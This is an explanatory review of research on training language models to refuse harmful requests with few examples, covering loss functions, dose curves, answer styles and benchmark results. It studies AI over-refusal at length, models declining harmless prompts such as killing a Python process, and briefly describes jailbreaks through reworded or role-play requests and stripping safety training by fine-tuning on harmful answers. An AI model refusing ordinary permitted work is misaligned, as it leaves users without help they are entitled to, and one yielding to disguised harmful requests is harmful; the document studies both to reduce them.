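# Data-efficient supervised fine-tuning for safe responses from language models

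## What safety fine-tuning does and when little data may be enough

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information in its weights, but it may answer a question with another question, because one question often follows another on a web page. Developers therefore train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests. For example, some of the prompts ask for help with a crime, and the paired answers decline to give it.

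Several research groups report that this part needed only a few hundred examples in some experiments and a single example in others. How to interpret these numbers depends on which model the researchers started from and what they counted.

### From base model to willing assistant

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found that base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters rarely gave a valid answer to an instruction. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers fixes this. A common choice is Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 such pairs generated by a language model. Nearly all the answers in such collections are attempts to help, so the model gets almost no practice in declining requests.

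In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from 2023, on Alpaca data alone. They then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law. They read the first 50 answers by hand and judged 44 of them unsafe. The model tended to disagree when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it wrote an argument for the claim when told to. Its unsafe answers therefore seem to come more from a trained habit of following instructions than from an inability to tell acceptable content from objectionable content.

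Some developers want that habit. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request so that researchers can measure dangerous skills that an ordinary assistant would refuse to show.

### The training loss

SFT adjusts the model's weights to make a given answer more probable. For a prompt $p$ and a target answer of $T$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write the loss as

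$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t}),$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. The prompt's own tokens normally add nothing to the sum: the model reads them but earns no credit for predicting them.

For example, the target answer to a request for a guide to burglary might be "I can't help", treated as three tokens. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, their negative natural logarithms are 1.609, 0.693 and 0.105, which add up to a loss of 2.408. This is also the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, so lowering the loss means raising that probability. If training moves the three token probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss drops to 0.380 and the probability of the whole refusal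 rises from 9% to 68%.

In this invented case, the first token accounts for two thirds of the starting loss. The upward push on each target token's raw score is one minus its probability, or 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 here, so the push is largest at the start of the response. Once the model has begun a sentence with "I can't", it continues much as it would have before training. The loss formula has no term for the harmful answer, which becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. A dataset of harmful prompts with refusals also doesn't show where refusing should stop.

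Training on human preferences supplies a comparison that SFT lacks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Yang and colleagues set it out, developers first run SFT, then collect people's rankings of pairs of answers and train a reward model to reproduce those rankings, and finally adjust the language model to score well with the reward model while staying close to its SFT version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

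$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The price is data of a more demanding kind: two answers for each prompt and a verdict on which is better, from people or from another model. SFT needs one answer. Some variants of SFT borrow part of the advantage by adding a penalty on unsafe answers.

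Most of the experiments on small safety datasets also train only a small number of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original weight matrices and adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices. Only the thin matrices are trained. If the original matrix is $d \times d$, the thin ones are $d \times r$ and $r \times d$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. Bianchi and colleagues set $r$ to 4 and adapted two matrices in each layer of LLaMA 7B. Since $d$ is 4,096 in that model, each adapter holds 32,768 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. A study can reduce the number of trained weights without reducing the number of training examples, and vice versa.

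### Terms for similarity and for results

A token embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent one token. A representation here is the vector of internal activations that the model computes for a whole prompt or training example. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages one layer's activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

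Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. When the vectors are activations, a few coordinates with very large values can determine the result. Tsatsos compared the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts in a base model with the corresponding direction in its successor. On raw activations, the cosine for one model pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used, so he rescaled the coordinates before drawing any conclusion.

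A refusal is an answer that declines to give the harmful help requested. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one, such as the test item "Where can I shoot a photo?" The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, as judged by a person, a classifier or another language model. If 12 of 200 harmful prompts succeed, the ASR is 6%. The ASR can differ from 100% minus the refusal rate. An and colleagues found answers that opened with a warning and then gave the dangerous information, and others that steered the user towards something safer without saying no. An answer can also be gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker.

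### Three starting points

Papers on data-efficient safety training start with models in quite different conditions, so applying a result from one model to another requires further evidence.

**Some developers start from a base model that has not been fine-tuned to refuse** and mix safety examples into the general instruction data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models. This may be partly because newer pre-training data contains text from ChatGPT, including refusals. But LLaMA 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. The researchers identified refusals by their opening phrases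 and warned that small changes to the prompt can shift the rates considerably.

The same model, LLaMA 7B, gave 44 unsafe answers out of 50 after training on Alpaca. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be meaningful. The figures are consistent with the idea that training only on helpful answers weakens whatever tendency to refuse a base model has.

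A company might take an aligned assistant, one that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and fine-tune it on its own documents or customer chats. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that such training can undermine safety even when the new data looks benign. The goal is then to preserve or restore the assistant's safe behaviour. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning had made several aligned models less safe, training on one safety example returned them to their earlier level of safety. Because the developers of those models had already given them safety training, this result is not evidence that one example would be enough for a base model.

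**Some aligned models refuse plain harmful requests but comply with reworded ones.** A harmful request that gets through because someone has rephrased it, or wrapped it in a story or role-play, is a jailbreak. More examples of refusing plain requests may teach such a model little, because it already refuses those. It needs to learn to respond the same way to the disguised versions. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected that skilled attackers would get past their models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies consistency training to this problem, which trains a model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the plain one.

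### What "data-efficient" counts

With a base model, "little data" usually refers to the number of safety examples or to their share of the training mix, and a dataset can be small by one measure but not the other. Bianchi and colleagues added up to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. In their mix with 500 safety examples, those examples made up 2.4% of the total. An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals from the same safety dataset to only 1,000 ordinary answers, so refusals made up to a third of the total. A developer who copied the number of examples but not the proportion could end up with a very different model.

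When an aligned model is fine-tuned further, how to measure the safety data it needs depends on when that data is added. Repairing the model afterwards may take as few as one safety example, so the number of examples is a sufficient measure. If the safety examples are instead mixed into the new fine-tuning data, their share of the mixture also matters, because the new dataset can be any size.

Fine-tuning against jailbreaks may not require anyone to write answers, even when there are many prompts, because the model's own response to a plain request can serve as the target for the reworded version. Bianchi and colleagues also avoided writing safe answers by hand, instead having GPT-3.5 Turbo generate them and then checking the results. Using the model's own responses, however, avoids the need for access to a stronger model that already refuses well.

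### Why a few examples might be enough

The usual explanation for why little data may be enough goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 prompts and answers. According to its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. Applied to safety, this suggests that a base model may already represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, so a few examples only have to teach it to refuse the harmful ones. The evidence for this hypothesis so far is suggestive and partly indirect.

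An and colleagues fine-tuned base models on answers alone, without the prompts, and included some refusals among the answers. The models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on complete prompt-answer pairs, although they needed more refusals in the training data to get there. These refusals explained the rule behind them, however, so the answers still carried information about which requests to refuse.

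Tsatsos trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate unsafe from safe prompts in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. On XSTest, a set whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text. On a second set, OR-Bench, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. So base models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary, but part of it is whether a prompt sounds harmful. If fine-tuning ties refusal to that signal, the model should also learn to refuse some harmless prompts.

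*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found that a probe could easily tell harmful prompts from benign ones using base Llama-3-8B's internal representations, but the two groups came from different datasets, so the probe may have picked up on their source or phrasing. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it answers.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they found that on mathematics and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples was enough to establish the style of the answers, but accuracy kept rising with more data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute some of the disagreement to loosely defined terms. They propose measuring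 the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result does not establish anything about refusal.

Declining a request may well be more a matter of style than solving an equation is. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) suggests this, finding that superficial knowledge, mostly stylistic patterns, makes up a significant part of what alignment adds, especially in safety and detoxification. If that is right, harmful answers should drop steeply with the first few safety examples and then level off, whereas the mathematics scores that Raghavendra and colleagues reported kept rising.

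## How many safety examples to add

A dose curve plots harmful answers against the number of safety examples in training. Bianchi and colleagues measured one on models from 2023. Roughly as expected, harmful answers fell early and then leveled off, but over-refusal rose over the same range of doses. Studies from 2026 suggest that on newer models, over-refusal often limits how much safety data is worth adding.

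### The Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment

Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which hired workers tried to get harmful answers out of a language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a safe answer to each question, usually a refusal, and rewrote the question as an instruction. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The researchers added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture for four passes through the training data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

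A smaller language model, fine-tuned on the workers' ratings, scored the harmfulness of the test answers from 0 to 4. Scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. All three models followed a similar pattern, and OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same trend. On malicious instructions, LLaMA 7B with 500 safety examples averaged 1.22. MPT-7B-Chat, a chat model whose training data included an earlier Anthropic safety dataset, scored 1.65 on the same prompts.

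These scores are useful for comparing models but hard to interpret on their own, because the scoring model was trained only on red-team conversations and rated even good answers to ordinary prompts as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful examples to its training data fixed this problem, and the new version's harm scores were still lower for models trained on more safety examples.

Two of the researchers also compared answers by hand from LLaMA 7B with no safety data and the versions with 500 and 2,000 safety examples, without knowing which model had written each answer. They used 50 malicious instructions, 50 general instructions, and 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The safety-trained models did better on the malicious instructions and showed no big drop in quality on the general ones. On the harmless prompts that sound harmful, the researchers often preferred the model without safety data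 because the others tended to refuse.

Adding 2,000 safety examples barely changed the model's general ability. Accuracy went from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. ChatGPT, acting as judge on 300 general prompts, rated the model's answer above an older OpenAI model's 30% of the time without safety data and 33% with it, a difference within the margin of error. But benchmarks like these contain few requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones, so a model can score just as well while refusing too many harmless requests.

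The experiment measured over-refusal with a version of XSTest that had 50 harmless prompts, including figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden"). Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples, and the model trained on 2,000 of them responded to more than half of the prompts with exaggerated caution. With only 50 prompts, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so small differences between models trained on similar numbers of safety examples are not reliable.

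Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If so, a developer who has already added 500 refusals may gain more from adding 500 of these harmless prompts with helpful answers than from adding 500 more refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a training set based on this idea, which alternates difficult harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones.

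### Questions, instructions and opinions

The same number of examples can have different effects depending on how the requests are phrased. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original red-team questions, on the rewritten instructions, or on an even mix of the two. Models trained only on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained only on instructions, and their average harmfulness, though still low, was higher. The mix did about as well as instructions alone, and accuracy on the general benchmarks was similar for all three.

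The phrasing of test prompts also matters. Even the model with no safety data mostly disagreed with hateful claims when asked for its opinion, so a developer who tested only with opinion questions would have concluded that no safety examples were needed. The researchers note that they built many of their test prompts by adding fixed phrases, such as "Do you think that", so their results cover a narrow range of wording.

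### Count, share and repetition

The 500 safety examples in this experiment were only 2.4% of the mixture, though the experiment is usually summarized as showing that a few hundred are enough. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites it as evidence that a small amount of safety data has a large effect, but uses 200 safety examples in a mixture of 2,000, or 10%. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) combined 256 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset with 1,024 general ones, a safety share of 20%. A developer with 20,000 general examples would need 5,000 safety examples to reach 20%, while one with 1,024 general examples would need only 26 to reach 2.4%.

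The number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size also affect the dose. Suppose there are $n$ safety examples and $m$ general ones, and the developer trains for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ examples with learning rate $\eta$. Training then takes $E(n+m)/B$ updates. In simple gradient descent, each update moves the weights by $\eta$ times the average gradient of the batch, and safety examples make up a fraction $n/(n+m)$ of an average batch. The total weight on the safety gradients is therefore

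$$\frac{E(n+m)}{B} \cdot \eta \cdot \frac{n}{n+m} = \frac{\eta E n}{B}.$$

By the same reasoning, the general examples contribute $\eta E m/B$. The share of safety examples cancels out of the first expression, so the total push towards safe answers depends on the number of safety examples, the number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size. The share determines how much training on ordinary requests accompanies that push.

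| | Bianchi and colleagues, 500 examples | Kim and Kim, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| General examples | 20,000 | 1,024 |
| Safety share | 2.4% | 20% |
| Epochs | 4 | 10 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Safety examples in an average batch | 3.1 | 12.8 |
| Updates in the full run | about 640 | 200 |
| Total safety weight, $\eta E n/B$ | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Total general weight, $\eta E m/B$ | 0.0625 | 0.0160 |

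By this measure, the mixture with half as many safety examples has about 2.5 times the safety dose and a quarter of the general training to balance it.

The formula can identify runs that are not comparable, but it can't predict a refusal rate. Gradients shrink as the model learns an answer, so a tenth pass over the same refusal adds less than the first. Common optimisers also rescale the gradients, and the two studies used adapters of different sizes on different parts of the model. The formula also doesn't account for variety. Ten passes over 256 prompts give the same total as one pass over 2,560 different prompts but cover fewer kinds of harm.

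The count of safety examples can be too low if the general data contains unlabelled refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on the Open Assistant conversations, and judged 24 of its 50 answers to malicious instructions unsafe, compared with 44 of 50 for LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca alone. They concluded that the Open Assistant data probably included some safety examples.

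In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five Arabic-capable assistants of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When refusals made up 100% of the training data, three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 updates, and the other two within 30.

Adding ordinary examples made the models selective again, but the best share of refusals varied by model. With 5% refusals in the mixture, ALLaM-7B refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones. With 30%, it refused 94.7% and 28.1%. Fanar-1-9B refused only 79% of harmful prompts at a 5% share and needed 20% to reach 90%. Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the amount of training across their mixtures, so they treat these shares as promising settings for particular models and make no claim about the share's general effect.

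Their checkpoints also show that longer training does not always increase refusals. On the mixture with 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while its refusal of harmful prompts stayed above 92%. Stopping early to limit exposure to the refusal examples would therefore have produced a worse model. The model may have learned to refuse quickly and needed more training on the ordinary examples to learn when not to.

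### Dose curves on newer models

Kim and Kim came closest to repeating the 2023 experiment, using four base models released in 2024. They kept the 1,024 general examples and raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. They also varied the answers, using a refusal alone, a refusal followed by a reason, or the reason alone. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench test set that the model answered, followed by the percentage for harmless XSTest prompts. A good model has a low first figure and a high second one.

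| Safety examples (share of mix) | Refusal alone | Refusal and reason | Reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (20%) | 3 / 48 | 2 / 39 | 2 / 71 |
| 512 (33%) | 0 / 32 | 1 / 37 | 2 / 75 |
| 1,024 (50%) | 1 / 24 | 0 / 36 | 3 / 71 |
| 2,048 (67%) | 1 / 16 | 0 / 35 | 2 / 70 |

With 256 examples, the model gave almost no harmful responses on AdvBench, so eight times as much data could reduce them by at most three percentage points. When the examples contained only refusals, the extra data lowered performance on harmless prompts by 32 points. When they contained a refusal and a reason, the model already declined or only partly answered 61% of harmless prompts with the smallest number of examples, and the results worsened slightly as more were added. Giving only the reason avoided most of the damage on harmless prompts.

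The one gain from more data was on MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, where Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasons alone went from answering 6% to answering none. Gemma-2-9B showed no steady trend when trained on a refusal and a reason. Qwen2.5-7B became more cautious with more data even when trained on reasons alone, and the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 65% to 54%.

This curve has no points between 0 and 256 safety examples, so it can't show how few would have been enough. It also can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of the training mixture, which rose from 20% to 67% as the researchers added data. The comparison with the 2023 experiment suggests that share matters. LLaMA 7B mishandled more than half of the XSTest prompts only after training on 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of its mixture. Llama-3.1-8B did so after training on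 256 examples from the same source, or 20% of its mixture. The models, training settings and scoring rules also differed, so share may explain only part of the gap.

Bianchi and colleagues left open whether larger models need more safety examples. Kim and Kim found no sign that they do. They trained models from 2 to 72 billion parameters on the same 256 examples, and when the example responses gave a refusal and a reason, every model answered 5% or less of the plain harmful requests. But after the same training, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to an average of 21% of the prompts in four jailbreak-style tests. So even when adding more examples no longer reduces harmful answers to plain requests, that doesn't show that a model is safe against disguised ones.

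Two other studies from 2026 found that results can change in unexpected ways as the share of safety data changes. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data in the safety-training mixture from 10% to 60% for a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Over-refusal did not change steadily, and they located the turning point at 40% to 50% general data. The corresponding safety share would be very large in the 2023 experiment. But this model had already been trained separately on 291,223 instruction examples, so the share in the safety stage alone is a poor guide to the overall mix of its training data.

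*DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three aligned assistants on school mathematics problems mixed with safety data. As in the other studies, safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. In some cases, however, a larger share of safety data raised the attack success rate. The paper suggests that the selected examples may have covered too few kinds of harm, causing the model to overfit to them, or that some examples may have been of poor quality.

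### Running a dose curve and choosing where to stop

The right number of safety examples depends on the model and the rest of the training data, so developers have to find it by experiment. The training runs are small enough to make this practical. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. **Decide what to vary.** Adding safety examples to a fixed general set raises the count, the share and the number of updates together. To separate them, run a second series in which safety examples replace general ones and the total stays the same. Keep the learning rate, batch size and adapter settings fixed throughout.

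2. **Start at zero and roughly double the dose,** for example 0, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that any change comes from the added examples. Save several checkpoints from every run.

3. **Test each model on harmful prompts, harmless look-alikes and plain harmless prompts.** *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* does this with three harmful and three harmless test sets, and uses the plain harmless prompts as a sanity check. Include the phrasings that users will actually use, and reserve some prompts for a final test after choosing the dose.

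4. **Use enough prompts and repeat the promising runs.** If a model answers none of 100 harmful prompts, its true rate could still be nearly 4%. Menezes and colleagues enlarged their safety test from 16 prompts to 218, because with 16 even a difference between 93.8% and 75% could be down to chance. When Zbib and colleagues repeated their chosen settings with different random seeds, Fanar-1-9B passed their 90% target in only two of three runs.

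5. **Choose the stopping rule before looking at the results.** Zbib and colleagues required a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts and, among the settings that met this target, picked the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. They stress that 90% is only an illustration. Raising the target to 95% meant refusing between 7.8 and 23.4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts, and none of the settings they had tried for Fanar reached it.

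Suppose the test rates in the bare-refusal column for Llama-3.1-8B carry over to an assistant that receives 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless look-alikes in a month. Going from 256 to 512 safety examples would prevent about 3 harmful answers and turn away another 160 harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about weapons, but not if they are about insults. Going from 512 to 2,048 would turn away 160 more harmless requests and prevent no more harmful answers, so no plausible weighting of the two kinds of error would favour it.

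### Reducing preference data instead

Preference training usually needs much more data than this, and researchers have tried to reduce that amount too. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called Self-MOA and tested it on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. In each round, helper models expanded and disguised harmful prompts, the target model answered each one several times, and automatic judges scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Answers with sufficiently different scores became preference pairs. After about every 1,000 pairs, the researchers trained the target model on them with a form of DPO that handles two goals at once, then looked for weaknesses in the updated model.

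The models went through five to eight such stages. Saha and colleagues compared them with models trained on PKU-RLHF, a set of about 70,000 preference pairs labelled with human supervision. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. On harmful prompts, it scored 17.1% better for safety but 6.75% worse for helpfulness. On harmless prompts, the two sets of models were about equally helpful, and both were 4% to 5% less helpful than before safety training.

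The researchers did not train on a random subset of PKU-RLHF of the same size as their own data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from tailoring the prompts to each model's weaknesses. The method still uses thousands of pairs, more than the largest number of safety examples added in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment, and it sampled 1,000 candidate prompts in each of 15 rounds to find them. It mainly reduces human labelling. The researchers add that results may differ for models that start with their safety training intact, as most released assistants do.

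## How to write the safe answers

Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of the 2,163 safe answers in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset open with an apology that declines the request and then explain why. They then trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful prompts, varying only the answers. The version trained on the usual pattern answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while a version trained on answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request, without ever saying no, answered 80%.

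### Four styles of answer

A safe answer can refuse without explanation, refuse and give reasons, give reasons without an explicit refusal, or reason about the request before refusing it. In the table below, the middle column gives an invented training answer in each style, and the last column describes how a model trained on such answers replied to a harmless question.

| Style | Training answer to "Research ways to make counterfeit money" | Reply to "How can I kill a Python process?" |
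|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refuses in one sentence |
| Refusal and reasons | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Counterfeiting money is a crime and can lead to prison." | Refuses, then advises handling processes responsibly |
| Reasons alone | "Counterfeiting money is a crime and can lead to prison." | Explains the "kill" command |
| Reasoning, then refusal | "The request asks how to make fake banknotes, which is a crime. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Notes that this is a programming task, then explains the "kill" command |

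The first three replies come from an experiment by Kim and Kim, who put sample answers in a base model's prompt without training the model. The last comes from *Think Before Refusal*, which fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. These replies are selected examples, so they show what each style can do but not how often.

### Changing only the answers

Kim and Kim started with 256 harmful prompts and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite each answer as a short refusal followed by at least two sentences of reasons. The same model then produced variants by deleting the refusal or the reasons, moving the refusal to the middle or the end, or changing how directly the reasons described the request. A generic reason is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while a specific one is that counterfeiting money is illegal. Kim and Kim used the same general examples and training settings throughout.

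The results below show the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. Lower is better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, while higher is better on XSTest and on OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Refusal, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
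| Refusal in the middle of the reasons | 3 | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Reasons, then refusal | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Reasons alone | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reasons alone, generic | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| Reasons alone, naming the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Moving the refusal from the start of the response to the end raised the share of XSTest prompts answered by 21 percentage points, about two thirds of the gain from deleting the refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B all answered fewer XSTest prompts after training on opening refusals followed by reasons than after training on bare refusals. Only Qwen2.5-7B answered more, 37% compared with 31%.

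Answer length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each set of reasons to its first sentence, the training answers averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the bare refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the XSTest prompts after training on these shortened answers, compared with 48% after training on bare refusals. A developer who writes answers by hand may therefore need only one sentence per prompt.

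The pattern also held in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50% of the XSTest prompts after training on refusals with reasons and 75% after training on reasons alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 42% and 79%.

**The drawback is a small rise in harmful answers.** MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so the increase from 2% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B means four more harmful answers, which could be chance. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rates on the same test were 0% for refusals with reasons, 2% for reasons alone and 1% for reasons that named the request.

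Across the four main models, training on reasons that name the request led to more harmful answers than training on refusals with reasons. With the original judge, this happened in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 8 points. With GPT-5.1 as judge, it happened in seven, and the other was a tie. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. The largest increase was for Mistral-7B on MaliciousInstruct, from 0% to 8% with the original judge and from 0% to 1% with GPT-5.1. More data does not reliably remove this increase. With 512 safety examples and reasons alone, Mistral-7B answered 12% of MaliciousInstruct and Gemma-2-9B answered 11%.

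Leaving the refusal out of the training answers did not measurably increase harmful responses to jailbreak-style prompts. Averaged over four test sets, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 20% of prompts after training on reasons alone, 21% after training on refusals with reasons and 25% after training on refusals without reasons. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 15%, 16% and 27%.

Kim and Kim describe the effect on general ability as negligible. This is roughly true of the averages, but scores on some individual tests changed a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% after training on bare refusals and 69% after training on reasons alone, while Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 58% to 65%. Since the direction varies between models, a developer who changes the training answers should rerun the general tests.

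The over-refusal figures also depend on a strict judge, which counted any reply containing an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the reply went on to help. Human raters agreed with this judge more than with the alternatives. On XSTest, they judged that the model trained on reasons alone had answered 74% of the prompts, compared with 71% for the strict judge and 81% for a looser one. But Kim and Kim made this comparison only for that model. Models trained on refusals are more likely to apologise before helping, so part of the gap between 39% and 71% may come from unnecessary apologies rather than withheld help.

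Even so, the best variant did well for its size. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had much more extensive training, answered 85% of the prompts in XSTest, 7% in AdvBench and 4% in MaliciousInstruct.

### Why a stock opening may cause over-refusal

Kim and Kim propose that a prompt gives the model two kinds of signal, what the user wants and which words the user chose. If hundreds of training refusals to prompts with words like "kill" or "steal" begin the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains such a word, and the opening then leads to the rest of the refusal.

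They looked for this shortcut in the model's first-token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. An entropy of zero means that all the probability is on one token. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.04 after training on refusals with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, so the model trained on refusals concentrated its probability more there too.

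The researchers then blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the entropy changed. In 78 of 79 XSTest prompts, the model trained on reasons alone responded mainly to words that carried the meaning of the request. The model trained on refusals did so in only 7, responding to an isolated risky word in 48 and to words with little meaning in 24. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first token settles whether a model trained to open with an apology refuses, whereas a model trained on reasons can settle this later. Three further training experiments test the explanation more directly.

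Kim and Kim added a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", to every answer in the set with reasons alone. Over-refusal rose in all four models, so apologetic wording alone does not seem to explain the problem. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user and warned that working with pipes can be dangerous. It had apparently learned to follow the phrase with a warning.

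They also replaced the usual refusals with 15 that they wrote in different tones. If repetition causes the problem, variety should reduce it. The table shows the percentage of XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual refusal, then reasons | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 55 | 51 | 54 |
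| Varied refusals, then reasons | 55 | 63 | 44 | 43 |
| Reasons alone | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |

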